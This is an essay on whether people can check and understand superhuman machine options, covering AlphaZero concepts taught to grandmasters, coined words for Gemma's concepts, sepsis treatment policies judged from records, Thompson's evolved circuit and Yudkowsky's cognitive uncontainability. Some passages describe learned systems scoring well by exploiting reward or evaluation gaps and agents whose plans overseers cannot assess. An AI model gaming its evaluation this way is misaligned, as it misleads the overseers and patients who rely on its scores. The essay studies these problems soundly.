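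A few moves later, White's queen captures a piece in the centre, and Black's knight moves to g4, leaving the queen under attack from a bishop. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. The bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. Players usually count a queen as 9 points and a knight and bishop as 6 together, so this looks like a bad trade.

White doesn't get a quick checkmate in return and carries on bringing out pieces. But Black's pawn on h6 has weakened the cover around the king enough to give White the better position. If that pawn were not on h6, White would be losing, so the bishop's detour was essential, although this was not obvious from the position at move nine.

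Another puzzle for the same concept involves sacrificing a pawn in front of White's king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the players praised the ideas as "clever" and "very nice". They could therefore appreciate moves they hadn't thought of themselves. Finding similar moves in new positions was harder, and even after the lesson the players missed more than half of them.

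After the lessons, scores fell on two of the 13 concepts and stayed the same on three. In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move g4 before the lesson but later rejected its move a4 in another puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that players may sometimes have overthought the puzzles. After studying a dozen surprising solutions, a player might well distrust a move that looks ordinary.

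### How much the scores show

Four players are too few to support strong conclusions. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, and at least eight of ten would rise by chance about one time in eighteen.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which they call statistically significant. Their standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the average, is 0.12. That looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and three ties that add up to 11 extra puzzles can't give a standard error below about 0.32. A gain of 0.85 would still be hard to attribute to chance with an error of 0.32, but the result is much less certain than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

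The study also had no control group. Players learned in the lesson that the obvious move was often wrong, so they may have scored better afterwards just because they looked harder for unusual moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas.

Another possible explanation is that the grandmasters learned to play a little more like AlphaZero without learning the particular concepts. Student programs that trained on one concept also became better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in random positions, so a lesson on a single concept can teach something general. The researchers could check this explanation by giving a second group of players AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then the same test.

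This study counts an answer as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so this is usually a fair standard, but many positions have more than one good move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained the program four times and compared the networks in a famous opening position. Two networks gave a knight move a probability of around 90%, while the other two gave a pawn move a much higher probability than the knight move. Many experts think the moves are equally good. In a puzzle like that, a grandmaster could be marked wrong for a move that a separately trained AlphaZero would have played.

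The procedure could also miss a mistake by AlphaZero, because it derives the concepts from AlphaZero's preferences and tests both the student program and the grandmasters on whether they agree with it. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, the researchers could extract the error, teach it and record the result as learning. As in Go, they could catch this by playing out the position against varied opponents.

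Even so, testing people on new puzzles is a much better check of understanding than asking them whether an explanation makes sense, because following an explanation of a queen sacrifice is much easier than finding the next one. But someone can learn to find the right moves without knowing why they work, just as an imitative network can. The players' comments help show whether they understood the reasons. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance, which suggests the player understood at least part of the plan.

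### New ideas, or old ones weighted differently?

Before anyone looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues asked how many human ideas it contained. They took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of a human concept in each, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move, then trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict that value from the numbers inside the network.

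Many of the probes worked well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. For many concepts, they improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations also ended up close to those beginners learn. It seems that any strong player will tend to develop some of the same ideas because of the nature of the game.

For many concepts, though, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, and some did worse in its later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting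 towards "alien representations".

That may be so, but McGrath and colleagues raise the more mundane possibility that AlphaZero's later layers choose the move using concepts already computed in earlier layers. A failed probe in those later layers shows that a simple formula can't recover the human concept, but not what the network is computing instead.

Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference lies in how AlphaZero weighs and combines ideas. It puts less emphasis on material, the total value of the pieces, than human players do, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The bishop puzzle fits this account because it combines two old ideas that the grandmaster already knew, provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing a queen.

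"Care less about material" would be bad advice without the pawn on h6, because the same sacrifice would then lose. A player has to recognise when material matters less, and that ability may itself be the new concept. Schut and colleagues also point out that any description in ordinary words will make a new idea sound familiar, because those words already refer to familiar ideas.

One could test this by building on another experiment by McGrath and colleagues, which fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from six human concepts, including material, mobility and king safety. A researcher could adjust the weights in a similar formula using a concept's teaching examples, then check whether it picks AlphaZero's moves in the unseen puzzles. If it did, new weights for the six concepts would be enough to explain the concept being taught. If no weights worked, that concept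 would involve something beyond those six, though it might still be an idea that people already have.

### Words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the bishop puzzle and the pawn-sacrifice puzzle have in common. They could teach the concept by example but had no name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for such concepts. (Been Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies.) Chess players, for example, can discuss a game quickly because they share words like "fork" and "pin".

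Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that people can describe anything in existing words if they take long enough, but they ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They also think a new word guards against the common mistake of assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume that the unit tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can have a word for something without understanding it.

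Their method adds a made-up word to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjust only the new word's numbers until prompts that contain it produce the kind of answer they want. Using an unfamiliar word without this training may not work well. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance.

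To capture one of a model's own concepts, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma, an open model from Google, write several answers to each question and rate them. They then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" the new word. One of the "extremely not" answers was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, since Gemma often gives refusals its lowest ratings. The gap is small, but the word did capture something about Gemma's preferences.

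This resembles the AlphaZero method, which also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected options. A post on the forum LessWrong, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects that method to research on language models and mentions the researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without human labels should also work on superhuman systems. AlphaZero is encouraging evidence for this, but its preferences come from games that end in a win, a draw or a loss under the rules of chess. Gemma's ratings are not based on any such result, so the new word means "what Gemma rates highly", and those answers might still be bad.

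In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words. They checked each explanation by substituting it for the word in the prompt and seeing whether it had the same effect. Across seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words reproduced on average 92% of the change that the researchers had trained for. Longer explanations, which a second model summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, reproduced 83%.

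Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" as one of the word's synonyms. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean brief, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

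In a harder test, the researchers trained a new word to mean answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The researchers could pass this concept from one model to another without being able to say what made an answer probable.

They had chosen nearly all the other concepts themselves, so they knew what each word was supposed to mean and could see that "lack" was a strange choice. With a concept that people don't already have, they could judge a word only by its effect on the machine. "Lack" would pass that test but mislead anyone who took it as an explanation.

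## Sepsis treatments that doctors rarely give

A machine's unusual medical advice is much harder to check than an odd chess or Go move, as research on sepsis has shown. Researchers can test a move by playing on from the same position thousands of times, but doctors can't return a patient to the same condition and treat them again, or try a strange treatment just to see what happens.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both low blood pressure and too much fluid can harm the organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that decades of research have not settled how much fluid a given patient needs or when to start a vasopressor.

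### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Komorowski's team published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They developed it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals.

The system divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step it uses 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, to place the patient in one of 750 groups, called states. It then chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The team counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and used these counts as a simulated intensive care unit. They set a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The system then worked out which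 action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the system would have recommended them 30% of the time, mostly at low doses. The doses were familiar, because the team excluded actions that doctors had hardly ever taken in a given patient state. Its timing and choice of patients were unusual. Doctors knew of these options but had mostly not chosen them, without good evidence for or against them.

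The team estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a death rate of m gives an average of 100 − 200m, so these values correspond to death rates of roughly 22% and 8%, ignoring a small discount on later rewards. The team also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommended. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the AI Clinician's decision matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. But the AI Clinician had never treated a patient, so nobody had observed the effects of its decisions directly.

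### Judging a new policy by old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. A common method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to the outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. These patients stand in for similar patients whose doctors did something else.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of each patient as

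w = ∏ₜ [ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Here sₜ is the patient's state at step t and aₜ is what the doctor did. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would do the same, the bottom is the probability that doctors do it, and ∏ means multiplying the fractions for all the steps. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the patient's reward. If doctors give a drug to a quarter of the patients in some state and the new policy always gives it, each patient who received it gets a weight of 4 and the others get 0.

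The number of patients whose treatment matches the recommendations falls quickly with each step. If doctors took the recommended action 10% of the time at each of five steps, the chance that a patient received the whole recommended course would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Among 10,000 patients, the expected number of matches would be 0.1.

So probably nobody in the records followed the advice from start to finish, and the estimate is zero. If one patient did and survived, their weight is 100,000 and the estimate is 100,000 × 100 / 10,000 = 1,000, although no policy can score more than 100. These errors would average out over many sets of records, but researchers usually have only one or two. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, but if only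 one patient matches, the estimate is still 100 if that person lived and −100 if they died.

The table shows how many of 10,000 patients we would expect to match throughout, assuming that the steps are independent.

| How often doctors take the recommended action | Matching for 5 steps | Matching for 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,905 | 2,542 |
| 50% | 313 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |

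The more original the advice, the less evidence the records contain about it.

Researchers therefore check the effective sample size, which is the number of patients who contribute to an estimate. When Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis policy, an average of only 25 out of 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay is easier to match. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched only 167 patients.

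A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², also allows for unequal weights. If one of the 25 patients had ten times the weight of each of the others, the formula would give about 9.

Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors had taken the AI Clinician's recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which they offer as evidence that its advice was not outlandish. This is some reassurance about single decisions, but if doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, we would expect only about 3 in 10 million patients to be treated as advised for five steps. The team reduced this problem by assuming that the AI policy chose the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining actions, so that one mismatch would not reduce a patient's weight to zero. A mismatch still cut the weight by a factor of about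 700 if doctors chose that action 30% of the time.

### Losing the hardest cases

Gottesman and colleagues compared their learned policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment, and never giving fluids or vasopressors. On one of the weighted estimates, never treating anyone looked best. The only patients who matched that policy were those who had received neither treatment, and doctors mostly leave people untreated when they are not very ill. In principle the weights correct for this by giving a very large weight to any severely ill patient who went untreated, but the records had almost no such patients.

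In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same thing in the AI Clinician's published results. Its developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician gained from the same bias. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against the AI Clinician if it would have treated the patient differently. A system could score well just by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

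Komorowski and colleagues reply that a system exploiting this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They are right that their system had not just learned to withhold drugs. But recommending an unusually high dose can remove a hard case from the evaluation just as recommending none can, so their reply doesn't rule out the bias. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, had worked on the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which described the problem several months before the AI Clinician appeared.

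A system can also learn bad advice from the same gap in the records. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the usual treatments scored badly, while the records contained hardly any deaths after minimal treatment. A doctor would recognise this advice as absurd, but might not notice an equally unfounded recommendation for a slightly different dose.

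The advice also depended on arbitrary details. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and then repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. An unusual recommendation may therefore reflect only how the software happened to group the patients. The AI Clinician's developers chose the best-scoring of their 500 versions, which favours lucky ones. They then tested it on separate hospitals, which protects well against luck but not against a bias that the hospitals share.

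### Reasons missing from the records

Importance sampling assumes that the recorded state includes every factor that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Any such factor missing from the record is called a hidden confounder.

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are much sicker. Treatment cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in the sicker half and from 10% to 8% in the other half. Doctors treat 90% of the sicker half and 10% of the other half. In the records, 184 of the 500 treated patients die (37%), compared with 70 of the 500 untreated patients (14%). A system trained on these records would advise against a treatment that helps both groups, and ten times as many records would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

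Jeter and colleagues describe how this could happen with the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure might collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to people whose blood pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse and say they chose it partly because of the available data.

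Another example from Jeter and colleagues is less convincing. Their rebuilt version of the system recommended no treatment for a patient during many hours of low blood pressure. But they used data from different patients and one-hour time steps, so the original system might have recommended something else. Komorowski and colleagues also object to judging a policy by one patient.

Hidden differences between patients can also explain why deaths were lowest when doctors gave the recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the actual dose and the dose their own policy recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the doses agreed, but it had much the same shape when they replaced their policy with random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends a small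 dose will look good on this test. For the AI Clinician's version of the plot, Komorowski and colleagues averaged each patient's gaps over the whole stay. They acknowledge that a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match.

They also describe the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses, and say that it needs testing in clinical trials.

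### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, OVISS, examined only when to start one drug, vasopressin. In septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then compared the rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

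| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a group with a 40% death rate, that would mean a fall to about 35%.

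The study avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems. Doctors are much more likely to match a yes-or-no decision than one of 25 combinations of doses, and one-hour steps make a collapse in blood pressure harder to miss. Still, among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, the starting hour matched for only 14%.

Hidden confounders remain a concern because the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. A doctor who treats the infection quickly may also start vasopressin early, and the patient may survive because of the quick treatment rather than the vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could explain the whole benefit if it were linked to both following the rule and survival by risk ratios of 1.46. Prompt, attentive care might plausibly be linked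 that strongly to both.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in a critique of the study in *ABC’S of AI*, also question the reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point when the norepinephrine dose fell, and the small rewards could add up over many hours. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the system could earn points by starting vasopressin even if no more patients survived. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when they used two-hour steps.

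The rule did better than three simple alternatives, but Murray and colleagues consider these poor comparisons. One alternative started vasopressin only once norepinephrine passed 0.7 µg/kg/min, nearly twice the median dose at which doctors started it. They suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. They also note that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller benefit, if any, with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04).

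Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. But the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* already cites OVISS, alongside earlier trials, as support for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend.

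### Staying close to what doctors do

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions that doctors have taken often enough to evaluate, and to prefer policies similar to the doctors' own. More patients will then have received the treatment the policy recommends, which makes estimates of the policy's performance more reliable. They also suggest that a system could offer several treatments with different levels of confidence, which would increase this overlap further and leave the final choice to the doctor.

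Some newer methods build this caution into training. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to recommend steroid doses. This method lowers the estimated value of actions that have few examples in the records, much as other methods penalise an AI system for departing from human behaviour.

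The drawback is that the system can't recommend a rare treatment even when it is better. In the example with options A, B and C, a system restricted to actions that people take at least 5% of the time could never choose the rare option C, whether C is the best option or the worst. Gottesman and colleagues accept this drawback. They think records can help doctors imitate "the best doctors at their best moments", but they do not expect the data to reveal an amazing treatment that nobody has tried.

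Staying close to doctors' usual choices also doesn't correct for hidden confounders. In the example of the 1,000 patients, doctors gave and withheld the treatment equally often overall, and the records were still misleading.

### What a randomised trial can settle

A randomised trial deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides whether a patient gets the new strategy or the usual one, about half the patients follow the new strategy, however rare it was before. Each of those patients has an importance weight of 2 instead of 100,000. The coin toss also doesn't depend on how ill a patient looks, so hidden differences tend to balance out between the groups.

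Trials have tested or are testing parts of what these systems recommend. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes the design of ARISE FLUIDS, a trial that compares less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. The first approach broadly resembles the AI Clinician's advice, but the trial can't show whether the AI Clinician picks the right patients or doses.

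Another trial, VASSPR, addresses the question in OVISS more directly. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospitals start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The trial assigns each hospital one of these thresholds and later switches it to the other. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold when they think a patient needs something else, which protects patients but makes any difference between the two strategies harder to detect.

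In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that using vasopressin earlier does not reduce mortality. This counts against the simplest reading of OVISS, that earlier is better. The OVISS rule could still be useful if it identifies which patients benefit from an early start, but finding out would require a trial of the rule.

Studies of the AI Clinician have taken only small steps towards such a test. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a passive evaluation in British hospitals, and *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) describes a plan to observe 64 participants with the system running in real time. Neither design randomly assigns patients to treatment guided by the system, so neither could show that the system saves lives.

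A full trial is expensive because most plausible benefits are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 35%, researchers need about 2,900 patients. If the rate falls only to 38%, they need nearly 19,000. Randomising whole hospitals usually raises these numbers. A trial comparing the complete AI Clinician with usual care would reveal little about which of its recommendations for 750 patient states were good, and the result might not apply after the developers retrained the system.

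Doctors also need to be genuinely unsure which treatment is better before they can ethically randomize patients. The VASSPR researchers chose both their thresholds from within the range of current practice. No ethics committee would let them withhold treatment from half of the most severely ill patients because a learned policy recommended it. A committee would be right to refuse a trial of the policy that Gottesman and colleagues examined, but it would also refuse a trial of a good treatment that looked just as reckless.

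## A circuit its designer could not explain, and the limits of human understanding

Engineers can know that a machine-generated design works without knowing how, just as a randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing how. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a computer search for an electronic circuit, and it found one that did its job perfectly in a way he could not fully explain. Philosophers disagree about whether some good options are beyond all human understanding or whether people only need more time and better teaching to understand them. An overseer may have to decide on an option long before philosophers settle this.

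### A tone detector without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the incoming wave against a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. The circuit could use at most 100 cells, and many people thought it couldn't work. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of either tone lasts a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second.

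He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a string of bits into its memory. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it passed signals to its neighbours, which allowed 2^1800 settings, or about 10^542.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored the result. The next generation contained an exact copy of the best string and 49 new ones, which the algorithm made by splicing together high-scoring parents (70% of the time) and changing an average of 2.7 bits. The score was

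fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ i₁ − k₂ Σ i₁₀ |.

Here i₁ is the output voltage added up over a half-second burst of the 1 kHz tone, and i₁₀ is the same for the 10 kHz tone. Each sum covers five bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other, regardless of which tone is high. Thompson had to tune the constants carefully. When he left them equal, small quirks in the measurement gave points to circuits that just copied the input to the output, and the search never progressed beyond them.

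The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 650 generations, the best circuit gave a mostly steady output for one tone but still copied the other. At generation 2,550, the output had a shape that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared about 600 generations later.

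Each test lasted five seconds, so running 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. The search tested no more than 250,000 of the 10^542 possible settings.

### The cells that led nowhere

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first set aside every cell that had no path of wires to the output, which left about half of them. He then held the outputs of individual cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit performed worse. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of these had no path to the output. Holding the output of one of them constant still badly worsened the circuit's performance.

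Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a logic gate with an output of 0 or 1, but a gate is a few transistors that amplify their input strongly, and its voltage passes through all the values in between. Digital designers follow rules that keep those intermediate values from affecting the circuit's results. The search followed no such rules, so it could use any physical effect that raised the score.

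In later experiments, Thompson and a colleague partly explained why the unconnected cells mattered. The cells lay beside wires where tiny delays were critical, and interfering with the cells changed those delays.

They also found that the circuit was inactive for almost all of the high half of each wave. All activity stopped within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high and resumed only when the input went low again, 50 or 500 millionths of a second later depending on the tone. The output then settled on the right answer almost at once, even though nothing in the circuit had been active to time the high half.

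They confirmed this by measuring the chip's power use, monitoring its internal signals and building a detector for very short pulses. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that a small electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere on the chip during the pause, but they couldn't find it.

The circuit's reliance on such effects made it sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon it ran on. It worked perfectly within the 10°C range around 31°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output began to flicker for the 10 kHz tone. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, it flickered for the 1 kHz tone. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, although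 another 100 generations of evolution restored it. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

None of this should be surprising, because the score measured performance only on one corner of one chip at roughly one temperature. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Circuits that relied on effects peculiar to one chip would then have scored worse, but the tests would have covered only the conditions he thought to include.

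Thompson also explains that people don't design circuits like this because they would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon and how each affects the others. Instead, designers divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can influence each other, and treat each part as a simple unit. That keeps the circuit understandable, but it excludes most of the circuits a chip can form. In this case, designers had excellent reasons to use their method, but it led them to overlook a good option.

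The circuit was a new option that an expert would not have recognised as good from its plan. People may still be able to understand it, because the unexplained part seems to be an ordinary electrical effect that two people with limited equipment couldn't locate.

### Experiments that looked impossible

Physicists have had more success explaining designs found by machine. Mario Krenn and his colleagues wrote a program that searches for arrangements of lasers, crystals and mirrors that produce particular quantum states of light. Dharna and colleagues include this work among their examples of machine creativity because people at first dismissed some of the program's experiments as impossible and later confirmed them.

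When Krenn's team studied the program's output, they found a general technique, which they called entanglement by path identity. Two photons are entangled when measurements on them match in ways that separate descriptions of each photon cannot account for. The technique uses two crystals that can each produce a pair of photons that are not entangled. The physicists line up the paths so that nothing about a pair reveals which crystal it came from. The two possible origins then form a combined quantum state, and the photons come out entangled. Someone who knows quantum mechanics can follow this in an afternoon and then use the idea without the program.

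In 2025 Krenn and two colleagues did something similar for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. They published 50 designs found by computer. In simulations, the best could observe up to 50 times as much of the universe as the leading human design. The team also found physical ideas that were new to them by studying the best designs.

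Krenn's searches ran on a model of known physics, so anyone could calculate what each part of a design contributed, whereas Thompson's ran on a real chip, where effects that nobody had modelled could help the circuit work. An overseer who wants explainable designs therefore has a reason to prefer search in simulation. But the simulation may leave out something important, so people still have to build the design to know that it works.

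### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Yudkowsky imagines someone from the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth century cool their houses. They might sensibly suggest building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not suggest air conditioning. Even if they saw an exact plan of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything until someone told them how pressure affects the temperature of a gas and how electricity can drive a compressor.

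This is his illustration of strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable for us if it can use ways the world works that we can't currently model, so that we wouldn't expect its plan to succeed even after hearing all of it. People of the twentieth century are strongly uncontainable for people of the tenth.

He gives two arguments that we might be in a similar position. First, some domains are rich and poorly understood. His main example is human psychology, since people have often found very surprising ways to influence each other. Second, people in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as we do and were still missing most of physics, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have the true laws of the universe.

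He points out, however, that we know some domains very well. Chemists have measured how substances react and can derive the rules from the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. He also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why nobody has arrived, so the absence of visitors is weak evidence that even very advanced agents face limits we already know about.

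The argument from chemistry is a good one, but Thompson's chip shows how this kind of argument can fail. People who knew the rules of logic gates had reason to think that 100 gates without a clock couldn't time a slow wave. But those rules are a simplified description of the chip, and the search found a circuit that the description didn't cover. The chemistry argument is safer because it rests on a much more complete theory. An overseer who relies on an argument like this should ask whether the rules describe everything that can happen, or only what happens when people use the equipment as intended.

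The only reason people in the tenth century couldn't have understood an air conditioner is that nobody had taught them the physics. Every past example we can explain will likewise involve knowledge that people lacked but could have learned. Yudkowsky leaves open whether an advanced AI would have options that we couldn't understand even after seeing them succeed, as a chimpanzee can't understand an air conditioner.

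The tenth-century observer could also switch the machine on and feel the cold air. That would be good evidence that it cools a room, but not that it is harmless. For decades, many air conditioners contained gases that damage the ozone layer, and the engineers who built them didn't know this either.

### Minds that are closed to some ideas

Some philosophers think there are probably things no human could ever understand. Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp it. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with a species that understands everything.

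He adds that a property is no less real because some mind can't grasp it. Such a mind may even notice that something needs explaining. He imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never arrive at the idea of an atom, but it could still be puzzled by things that atoms explain.

McGinn's own example is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks we can't find that property through introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.

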